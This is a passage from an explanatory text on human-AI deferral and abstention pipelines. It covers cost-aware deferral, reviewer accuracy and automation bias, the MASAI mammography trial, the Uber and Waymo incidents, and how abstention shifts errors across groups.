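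An experiment on river temperatures also shows how much changing a model's threshold can help. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used a fixed model to predict days when the Columbia River would be warm enough to harm salmon. They set a penalty of 1 for each review, 3 for a false alarm and 100 for a missed warm day. Their deferral rule estimated the model's risk of error from six kinds of signal. Its average penalty was 0.567 per day, 78% less than that of the model alone, which implies about 2.6 for the model. But changing the model's threshold to suit the penalties reduced the average to 0.596 without any reviews.

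A version of Chow's rule that used only the model's confidence did better than both, at 0.416 per day. The six-signal rule ranked the model's errors slightly better but sent 44% of days for review instead of 31%, so better ranking does not always mean a lower loss. Because each missed warm day added so much to the loss, the six-signal rule had to detect a 1% risk of a miss, and it had only 1,195 training days to learn this from. Across 12 other models, the six-signal rule and Chow's rule each won six times.

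The model was already right on 93% of the days that the new rule sent for review, because at these costs even a small risk of missing a warm day justified a review. Yu and colleagues found that a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered the pipeline's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The costs were illustrative, and the simulated reviewers were as likely to be wrong on easy days as on hard ones, so real reviewers may do better or worse.

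### When reviewers' time is limited

If the agency can review only *k* claims, it should defer the *k* claims with the largest expected savings and stop early if no remaining claim has a positive expected saving. Yu and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable cost then falls with diminishing returns as *k* grows, because the saving from each review doesn't depend on which other claims the reviewer receives, and the claims with the largest savings are deferred first.

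In the agency's case, when all errors count equally, the first 500 reviews remove 0.23 errors each, the next 400 remove 0.115 each, and the next 900 remove 0.04 each. A limit of 2,000 reviews would let the agency stop after these 1,800, but a quota of 2,000 would require 200 more, which come from group F and add 19 errors.

With several reviewers, the agency also has to decide who gets which claim. Suppose two reviewers can each take one more claim. Reviewer 1 would be right on the first claim with probability 0.95 and on the second with probability 0.90. For reviewer 2, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. If the first claim goes to reviewer 1, who is better at it, reviewer 2 gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the claims raises it to 1.80.

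Alves and colleagues' system, DeCCaF, makes such assignments for a whole batch at once. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates each analyst's probability of being right. A solver then chooses the assignments with the highest expected number of correct decisions within each analyst's capacity. Both models give more weight in training to cases where an error costs more. DeCCaF needs a decision from only one analyst for each past case, which is what a fraud department would usually have.

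Alves and colleagues tested it on bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model first flagged suspicious applications, at thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% or 15% of the honest ones. DeCCaF then divided the flagged applications about equally among nine analysts and a classifier. The table gives the average cost of errors per 100 flagged applications, with a missed fraud costing 1:

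| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a false positive | Classifier alone | Random assignment | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 4.85 |

DeCCaF clearly beat random assignment in every row but the first. In the second row, adding analysts at random reduced the cost by about 0.6, and matching them to cases reduced it by another 0.6. These figures are weak evidence about real fraud departments, because both the applications and the analysts were synthetic. The researchers also designed each analyst so that their decisions would cost less, on average, than rejecting every flagged application.

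### Several limits at once

An agency may want to minimize errors while limiting reviews, false accusations and other outcomes. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) presents a way to handle these limits together. It covers review budgets, limits on the error rate in any class, requirements to defer unfamiliar cases, and several definitions of fairness between groups.

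Suppose the agency will not accept more false positives than the 140 its system makes alone. If it has to treat every claim in a group alike, it makes the fewest errors, 519, by deferring groups D and E. If it can split group C, it can also defer 475 of that group's 900 claims. False positives then rise from 83 to 140, false negatives fall from 436 to 360, and total errors fall to 500.

Charusaie and Samadi allow such splits by giving each option a probability for each kind of case. The average error rate and all the limits are then weighted sums of these probabilities, so the agency can find the best rule by solving a linear program, which is much easier than finding the best rule without randomness. They prove that without randomness, finding the best rule under a review budget can be as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves choosing items of different sizes and values to fit a limited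 space. Here the items are groups of identical cases. The difficulty comes from the data, whereas in the proof by Mozannar and colleagues it comes from the restriction to flat boundaries.

Charusaie and Samadi's method first estimates probabilities for each case, such as the chance that the reviewer is right, and then combines them into a decision. With *n* cases for tuning the second step, the amount by which the pipeline may exceed its limits shrinks roughly as √(log *n* / *n*), apart from the effect of errors in the estimated probabilities. They report that on two datasets, one on criminal reoffending and one on income, their method exceeded its limits by less than the methods they compared it with.

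### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

A designer cannot generally rely on confidence alone instead of studying the reviewer. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that even when the system and the reviewer both give calibrated probabilities, no sensible fixed rule for combining them, such as following whichever is more confident, is safe in general.

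The theorem concerns two or more agents, human or automated, who each give a calibrated probability that a case is positive. On its own, each agent answers "positive" if its probability is above 0.5. A deterministic rule combines the probabilities into one answer. If the rule is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every population, it must essentially always follow the same agent. It can depart from that agent only when another agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, or when the chosen agent's own probability is exactly 0.5.

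The running example can show how a rule fails. Suppose the agency defers C, D and E to a new reviewer without measuring that reviewer's errors. This reviewer gives only two probabilities:

- 0.59 for 580 claims, which consist of all 340 frauds in A, B and F and 240 honest claims in C, D and E.
- 0.07 for the other 9,420 claims, which include all 660 frauds in C, D and E.

Both probabilities are calibrated, since 340/580 is 0.59 and 660/9,420 is 0.07. The errors are:

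| | Groups A, B and F | Groups C, D and E | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 180 | 500 | 680 |
| Reviewer alone | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Pipeline that defers C, D and E | 180 | 900 | 1,080 |

The pipeline makes more errors than either party alone because it assigns each set of claims to the party that is worse at it. This reviewer is an extreme, invented example, but the calibration of the two parties doesn't rule such a case out.

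In the general proof, Peng and colleagues build such a population for any rule that does not essentially always follow one agent. For each agent, such a rule must contradict that agent on some combination of probabilities. They construct cases with this combination and make the rule's answer wrong on all of them. They then add cases with the opposite label, in the right proportions to keep every agent calibrated. In this population, the rule is less accurate than the agent it contradicted and no more accurate than the others. Repeating this for every agent and mixing the populations in equal parts gives a population in which the rule is less accurate than every agent.

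Certainty is an exception because a calibrated probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong, whatever the other agents predict. An agency can therefore safely put one party in charge and let a second overrule it only when the second is certain. A probability of 0.95 is not enough, because even if 95% of the claims that the system scores at 0.95 are fraudulent overall, the share may be much lower among those the reviewer would clear.

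The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not mean that a fixed rule will usually fail. It also applies only to decisions between two labels where every error counts the same. For example, if the agents are scored by the squared error of their probabilities, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worst agent.

The theorem does not apply when there is information about how the agents' answers and the true labels occur together. That information can be an assumption. For example, if the agents make their errors independently, a majority vote can be more accurate than each of them, but Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally guarantee this independence between a person and an algorithm. The alternative is to learn from past cases that both the person and the algorithm judged and whose true labels are known, as the training methods for deferral do. With such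 records, the agency in the example would see that it should reverse its rule. If the new reviewer decided A, B and F and the system decided C, D and E, the pipeline would make 500 errors instead of 1,080.

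## Measuring how reviewers' errors change with the cases they receive

The reviewer who reduced the benefits agency's total to 483 errors caught 80% of frauds and cleared 85% of honest claims, whichever groups the agency deferred. Real reviewers' accuracy can change with how often they see fraud, what the system shows them and how much they trust it.

A lower catch rate can wipe out the benefit of deferral. Groups C, D and E contain 660 frauds and 1,140 honest claims, and the system makes 180 errors on the groups it keeps:

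| Reviewer's catch rate | Frauds the reviewer misses | Honest claimants the reviewer accuses | System's errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 132 | 171 | 180 | 483 |
| 70% | 198 | 171 | 180 | 549 |
| 60% | 264 | 171 | 180 | 615 |
| 50% | 330 | 171 | 180 | 681 |

At a catch rate of 50%, the pipeline makes 681 errors, one more than if the system decided every claim, and the agency has paid for 1,800 reviews. The reviewer's error rate on the deferred claims has risen from 16.8% to 27.8%, just above the break-even rate. The system's selective error rate stays at 2.2% throughout.

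At a catch rate of 50%, reviewing group D still removes 55 errors, but reviewing C adds 18 and reviewing E adds 38. The agency would do better to defer only D, which would leave 625 errors. Reviewing C reduces errors only if the reviewer catches more than 60% of the frauds in that group, and reviewing E only if the reviewer catches more than about 64%.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, even if it is just as visible. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

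*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a similar gap among radiologists. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They may also have concentrated harder in a study session than during normal work, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

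Part of the effect arises because people require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, so they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms. If the agency's reviewer caught only 50% of frauds but now cleared 95% of honest claims, the pipeline would make 567 errors instead of 681. False negatives would replace some of the reviewer's false positives.

A deferral rule also changes the base rate in the cases reviewers receive. Frauds make up 10% of all claims but 37% of those in C, D and E. A reviewer who moves from ordinary claims to this queue may catch a larger share of the frauds but also wrongly accuse honest people more often. Auditors who check the claims the system clears in A and B may miss a larger share of the frauds, because only 2% of those claims are fraudulent. A catch rate measured in one queue is therefore a poor guide to the catch rate in another.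 It may also fall within the same queue, for example if a better classifier starts to decide most of the frauds itself.

### Wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information indicates the advice is wrong. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem the system did not flag. Reviewers of deferred cases can show this bias when they see the system's tentative answer.

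*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured how withholding some of an AI model's scores affected 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition's three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient may have any combination of them. Each clinician read descriptions of nine real cases and chose treatments. They had no help from a computer for the first three cases. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned the clinicians to one of two groups. One group saw the model's score for every possible cause. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some scores.

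The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld all the wrong ones and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of the total withheld. The table gives the results for these mostly wrong predictions only:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld, with a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate (needless treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
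| False negative rate (missed treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Seeing the predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points and increased both kinds of error. They also had the patient's history, test results and chest X-ray, so they had the information to disagree with the predictions.

Right advice helps reviewers, so whether to show the system's answer depends on how often it is right. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effects of both right and wrong advice with 198 online participants, who judged whether photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. The study used 80 photographs on which a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's tentative answer was right for exactly half. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each of four conditions: with no information about the model, with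 a note that it had deferred, with its prediction, and with both.

Compared with no information, seeing only the model's prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the prediction was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute the difference to people already tending to agree with the right predictions, which left fewer answers to change. Only 45% of people agreed with the wrong predictions before seeing them.

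By these figures, showing the prediction helps on balance only if it is right more than 63% of the time. The model was right on 97.8% of the photographs it decided but on only 57.7% of those it deferred. Deferred cases are the ones where the system's prediction is least reliable, which is a good reason to hide it from reviewers, at least until they have recorded their own answer.

### The message that the system has deferred

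Reviewers who are not shown the system's answer may still know that it deferred. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, this knowledge improved accuracy. Participants were right on 58.4% of the photographs when they had no information and on 61.9% when they saw only the note about deferral. The researchers suggest that people expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder, but they did not measure attention.

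Even 61.9% is low compared with the accuracy of the volunteers who originally labelled the Serengeti photographs, who were individually right about 96% of the time on a broader set. The people and the mix of photographs were different, but the gap shows that accuracy on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to accuracy on deferred ones. When participants did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. If those rates held for all the photographs the model deferred, people would be right on about 60% of them, hardly better than the model's 57.7%.

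Withholding the wrong predictions brought clinicians' false positive rate back to its original level, but their false negative rate stayed at 42%, compared with 31% without AI. The message seems to have made them less likely to treat patients who needed treatment. The rise in false negatives was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from the original 62% to 55% was not.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message as a hint that the patient did not have the condition. That would be a misreading; the clinicians had ticked a box confirming they understood that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. Alternatively, the scores still on display may have made those causes come to mind more easily. The false negative rate rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 points among those who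 had, but the subgroups were too small for a reliable comparison.

In the clinical experiment, the three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the later errors. Random assignment protects the comparison between the two groups that had AI from this problem, but not the comparison with the first three cases. The experiment was also an online survey, in which no patient depended on the answers.

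The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the same kind of message helped in one and did harm in the other. People made one decision per photograph in the Serengeti test but three per patient in the clinical test, often with advice on only some of the three. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would carry over to other data or to people with more expertise. The safest conclusion for a designer is that the message is part of the system and needs its own test. Many studies of deferral don't include this test because they combine a model's answers with decisions that people made earlier, without knowing about any model.

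### Less effort when the system seems good

A reviewer may also stop checking if the system is usually right. Dell'Acqua describes this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A person can accept the system's answer or make the effort to check it, which always reveals the truth. The person checks only if the chance that the answer is wrong is high enough to justify the effort. This is Chow's rule again, except that the person sets the threshold, based on how much effort checking takes them.

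Suppose a reviewer considers the effort of checking a case as bad as 0.1 of an error, and every answer from the system has the same chance of being wrong. If that chance is 25%, the reviewer checks every case and no errors remain. If a better system is wrong on only 8% of cases, the reviewer checks none of them and all of those errors get through, so more errors remain than with the worse system. The effect would be smaller, and might disappear, if the reviewer made mistakes even when checking.

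Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications and had to pick the candidates with good mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua knew from an international skills survey. The recruiters worked either alone or with recommendations from one of three systems, and those with a system knew roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figure for each system is the average for recruiters working alone plus the system's estimated effect.

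| Help | Accuracy of the system alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20 |
| "Bad" AI | about 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| "Good" AI | about 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| "Perfect" prediction | over 99% | 84.8% | 19 |

The difference between 74.4% and 75.4% is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker system did better on a ten-point scale that also accounted for their confidence, but this result was only borderline statistically significant. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the findings clear and striking, which is too strong for the evidence on accuracy.

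The evidence on effort is better, but it does not quite fit the title. Recruiters with the good system spent about as long on each application as those with no system, while the weaker system made recruiters spend about ten seconds longer. Knowing that the weaker system made many mistakes may have kept them alert, or they may have needed time to resolve disagreements with it.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the good system alone would have been right on 85% of applications, so adding a recruiter raised the number of errors from 15 to about 26 in every 100. The comparison between the two systems doesn't show this larger loss. Collins also notes that the descriptions given to the recruiters differed in more than the accuracy figure. One system was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well", for example, so the wording may have caused some of the effect.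 He expects the results on time and effort to hold up better than the result on accuracy.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Experienced staff do not always follow a wrong score. Call workers at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that rates the risk to the children from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged cases in which the risk that a child would have to leave home was above a certain level, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases without investigating. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been producing wrong scores.

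Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown on their screens. They studied 12,680 reports from before the tool's introduction and 10,946 from after it. Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. After its introduction, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that should have had a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest.

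But the workers did not follow the tool blindly. When the score on the screen was too low, their odds of investigating were about 1.7 times as high as for other cases with the same correct score. If they had trusted the screen, the odds should have been lower. They could draw on what the caller had told them and the family's records, which the fault in the tool had not altered. The workers also showed some automation bias. When a flag should have appeared but did not, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower, with the other factors held constant.

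The fault did not affect cases at random, which limits how much credit the workers can take. Among the cases they investigated, those whose scores were too low were more likely to lead to services for the family or be reopened. The workers may have recognised the families who needed help, or these families may have been at higher risk than even the correct score indicated. Fogliato and colleagues consider the lack of random assignment a crucial limitation.

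Unlike the clinicians, the child-welfare workers did this job every day, with real families and information from outside the tool. These differences may matter. A reviewer who has only the system's inputs is less likely to notice when its output is wrong.

### Breast-cancer screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the best measured example of a pipeline that uses a system's score to allocate human work. In the usual Swedish procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported version, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so a person still read every mammogram.

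The trial assigned almost 106,000 women at random to one of the two procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, published the final results, including the interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next routine test. The counts below appear in NDTV's *AI-Supported Mammography More Effective Than Standard Screenings For Breast Cancer*:

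| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the AI-supported procedure found 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The often quoted figure of 20% more cancers comes from an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women. The false-positive rates of the two groups differ by no more than rounding, since The ASCO Post gives a specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared) of 98.5% for both.

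This is good evidence that a pipeline can reduce one kind of error without increasing another. The radiologists found more cancers and had less work, yet false positives did not rise measurably. False positives should have risen if the radiologists had merely become quicker to suspect cancer.

The evidence that fewer cancers were missed is weaker. There were 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference of 11 cases. With counts this small, the true effect could plausibly range from about 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that the new procedure was not appreciably worse, and it did.

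The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs care. Each percentage is a share of the cancers found at screening or before the next screening, and there were 420 of these in the AI-supported group but 355 in the other. The groups were almost the same size, and random assignment should have given them similar numbers of cancers. Chance could explain some of the gap of 65, but probably not all of it.

AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but interval cancers fell by only 11, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within the two years. Some were probably cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding them earlier is a benefit if early treatment works better. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The expert panel takes the first view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and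 had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later rounds of screening should help settle the question.

The trial measured the whole pipeline, so its totals cannot show how well each stage worked. The software chose whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and, as Lund University explains, it also marked suspicious areas in the images. The extra cancers could have been detected because of the second reading of high-risk mammograms, the marks or the radiologists' knowledge of the risk score.

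They could also mask additional missed cancers among mammograms with low scores. Cancer is rarer in these mammograms, so a radiologist who reads them alone may become less watchful, as the prevalence effect predicts. Better detection among mammograms with high scores could outweigh those misses. To find out, researchers would need to report interval cancers separately for each score and, ideally, test the marks and the choice of readers in separate randomized comparisons.

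The low scores matter because many missed cancers may have received them. In the retrospective study of different software versions, the older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening but only 45.0% of the interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged. If the scores in MASAI behaved the same way, more than half of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer had only one reader.

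The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports further limits the researchers acknowledged. The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. Less experienced radiologists may rely more heavily on the AI's marks.

### Two driving cases

In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path.

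The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held back hard braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had introduced the delay because the software often raised false alarms, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard, or the operator time to take over. But the operator had been looking at her phone, and the car sounded no warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

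Action suppression reduced false positives but increased false negatives, and Uber relied on the operator to catch these. She had to watch for a very rare event in a car that usually managed without her. Some months earlier, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter their complacency. One crash is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed, but the pipeline had no second safeguard if the operator looked away.

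A person can also fail to respond because too many cases arrive at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said in a statement a few days later that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit junctions that day. The requests piled up, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

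Each request may have been sensible by itself, but the same event made many cars uncertain at the same time. Suppose 30 requests arrive every minute and staff can answer 20. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take half an hour to reach the front. The average abstention rate over a year can be low even if requests overwhelm the staff for an afternoon. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That shortens the queue because the system decides more cases itself, but any errors on those cases would then be the system's.

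### What to monitor

Many governments require a person to oversee automated decisions, but they seldom ask for evidence that the person can do it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight they call for. Green proposes that an agency should have to justify its arrangements with evidence before it may use the algorithm. The results from Allegheny County suggest that the answer varies between workplaces, so the agency also needs to keep measuring after it starts. Four checks cover the main ways in which reviewers' errors can change:

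- Seeded cases. The agency mixes claims with known answers into the reviewers' queue without identifying them. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 known frauds, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 71% to 87%, safely above the 64% needed for reviewing group E. With 24 of 30, it would be about 63% to 90%, which is not quite enough. The seeds should resemble the claims that the system defers, and should include honest claims in the usual proportion, about 170 for every 100 frauds. Otherwise they change the base rate and perhaps the behaviour the agency wants to measure.

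- Blind second reading. A second reviewer decides a random sample of the deferred claims without seeing the first decision or the system's tentative answer. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 20% of claims, they are wrong on at least 10% on average. Agreement proves less, because both may miss the same fraud.

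- Queue length. The agency records how many claims are waiting, how long the oldest has waited and how much time reviewers spend on each one. A sudden drop in time per claim may mean that people have started to approve claims without reading them. The agency also needs to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full, since clearing every waiting claim and blocking every waiting claim produce opposite errors.

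- Audits of cases nobody reviewed. The random sample of cleared claims that gives the agency its estimate of missed frauds also depends on people. Frauds are so rare in groups A and B that the investigators may miss some themselves, so the agency should seed this sample too and correct the estimate for the share of known frauds they fail to find.

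## Checking which groups of people the errors move to

When the benefits agency's system abstains on groups D and E, its selective error rate falls from 6.8% to 4.0%. The total does not show whose claims the remaining errors affect. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants are self-employed, and their frauds look more like ordinary claims than other people's do:

| | Claims | Errors if the system decides all | Error rate | Claims decided after abstention | Errors | Selective error rate |
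|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 150 | 15.0% | 830 | 125 | 15.1% |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 530 | 5.9% | 8,270 | 235 | 2.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 680 | 6.8% | 9,100 | 360 | 4.0% |

Abstention slightly raises the error rate for self-employed claimants but halves it for everyone else. The system also abstains on 17% of self-employed claimants, compared with 8% of the others.

This can happen even though the scores are calibrated for claimants as a whole. In group B, 5% of all claims are fraudulent, but the rate among the self-employed might be 20%. Most of the system's errors on self-employed claimants would then occur at low scores, far from the band in which it abstains.

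The partition identity also holds within each group of people. Abstention therefore lowers a group's selective error rate only if the system would have been wrong more often on the cases it sets aside than on all the group's cases. For the self-employed, it would have been wrong on 25 of the 170 claims it set aside, or 14.7%, just below the 15.0% error rate across all their claims.

### Accuracy by group as abstention rises

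*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in five datasets. In each one, models tend to rely on an attribute that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. The researchers formed a group for each combination of label and attribute, then raised the abstention rate and tracked the accuracy of the group that had been least accurate when the model answered every case.

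| Dataset | Task | Misleading attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as abstention rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | hair colour in photographs | gender | fell |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CheXpert-device | fluid around the lung in X-rays | chest tube or other support device | sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
| CivilComments | toxic online comments | mention of Christianity | sometimes rose, sometimes fell |
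| MultiNLI | how two sentences relate | negation words | rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, as coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on the X-ray data can learn to detect the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose illness may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

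Jones and colleagues also compared each system with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spread them across the groups at random. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst-performing group, so they were less fair than a system that ignored groups when abstaining.

### Confidence margins

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give every case a margin, which is the system's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if its answer is wrong. With two classes, they measure confidence as half the logarithm of the model's estimated odds that the answer is right. A confidence of 0 means a probability of 50%, and a confidence of 1 means about 88%.

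At a threshold *τ*, the system is right on cases with a margin of at least *τ*, wrong on those at −*τ* or below, and abstains on the rest. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of a group's margins, the group's selective accuracy is

(1 − *F*(*τ*)) / (*F*(−*τ*) + 1 − *F*(*τ*))

Jones and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, a group's accuracy never falls if the system is right on at least half the group's cases at full coverage, and never rises if it is right on fewer than half. The result holds when the group's margins are symmetric around their mean and the logarithm of *F* is concave below that mean, as it is for a bell curve.

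The table works this out for three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1:

| Average margin in the group | Accuracy at full coverage | Share decided at a threshold of 1 | Accuracy on decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% |

The first two groups both gain accuracy, but the better one gains more. The third loses accuracy because the model's confident answers for that group are mostly wrong. It resembles the worst group in CelebA, where the model was right on fewer than half of the cases.

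Abstention may not help a group with lopsided margins, even if the group's full-coverage accuracy is above 50%. In the Waterbirds and X-ray data, the worst groups started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors, and their accuracy rose and then fell as the system abstained more. Similarly, the system is right for 85% of the agency's self-employed claimants, but abstention does not help them.

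In any group, the system is wrong on about half the cases with a margin near zero, so the first abstentions each remove about the same number of errors, whichever group they affect. If one group has three times the error rate of another, the system must therefore abstain on at least three times as large a share of that group's cases to reduce its errors by the same proportion. People in that group then wait for a decision more often.

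### Training for equal accuracy

If abstention tends to magnify existing differences between groups, one remedy is to remove those differences first. Jones and colleagues tried group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which trains a model to reduce the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. This made accuracy at full coverage much more similar across groups. Abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, at nearly the rate of the imaginary system that spread its decisions at random. Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, which an agency may not have.

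A later test was less encouraging. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained models on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments data. With ordinary training, abstaining on 30% of comments cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. But comments that mentioned white people initially had an error rate 19.9 percentage points higher than comments that mentioned no identity group, and abstaining narrowed this gap only to 11.4 points. For comments that mentioned women, the gap almost vanished.

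In Surana's study, the overall error rate of the model trained with group DRO rose as it abstained more, because its confidence no longer indicated which answers were right. But group DRO had also failed to equalise accuracy between groups. When the model answered every comment, the accuracy gap for comments mentioning white people was 20.5 points, slightly larger than with ordinary training. The result does not contradict what Jones and colleagues found for models that do reach similar accuracy across groups, but it shows that an agency cannot assume the training method has equalised accuracy. Surana's study is a single-author preprint, and only 276 of the test comments mentioned white people.

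### Unequal base rates force unequal error rates

Even a well-trained system cannot equalise every error rate if the base rates differ. Chouldechova set out the reason in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be a group's base rate, FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates, and PPV its positive predictive value, the share of positive decisions that are right. Then

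FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. True positives are a share *p* · (1 − FNR) of all cases. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the two gives the share of all cases that are false positives, and dividing that by 1 − *p*, the share that are truly negative, gives the false positive rate.

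Suppose the agency's fraud unit receives 1,000 suspicious claims from each of two districts, North and South. Its system has a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fraudulent claims | 300 | 500 |
| Frauds caught | 240 | 400 |
| Honest claimants accused | 60 | 100 |
| All honest claimants | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 8.6% | 20.0% |

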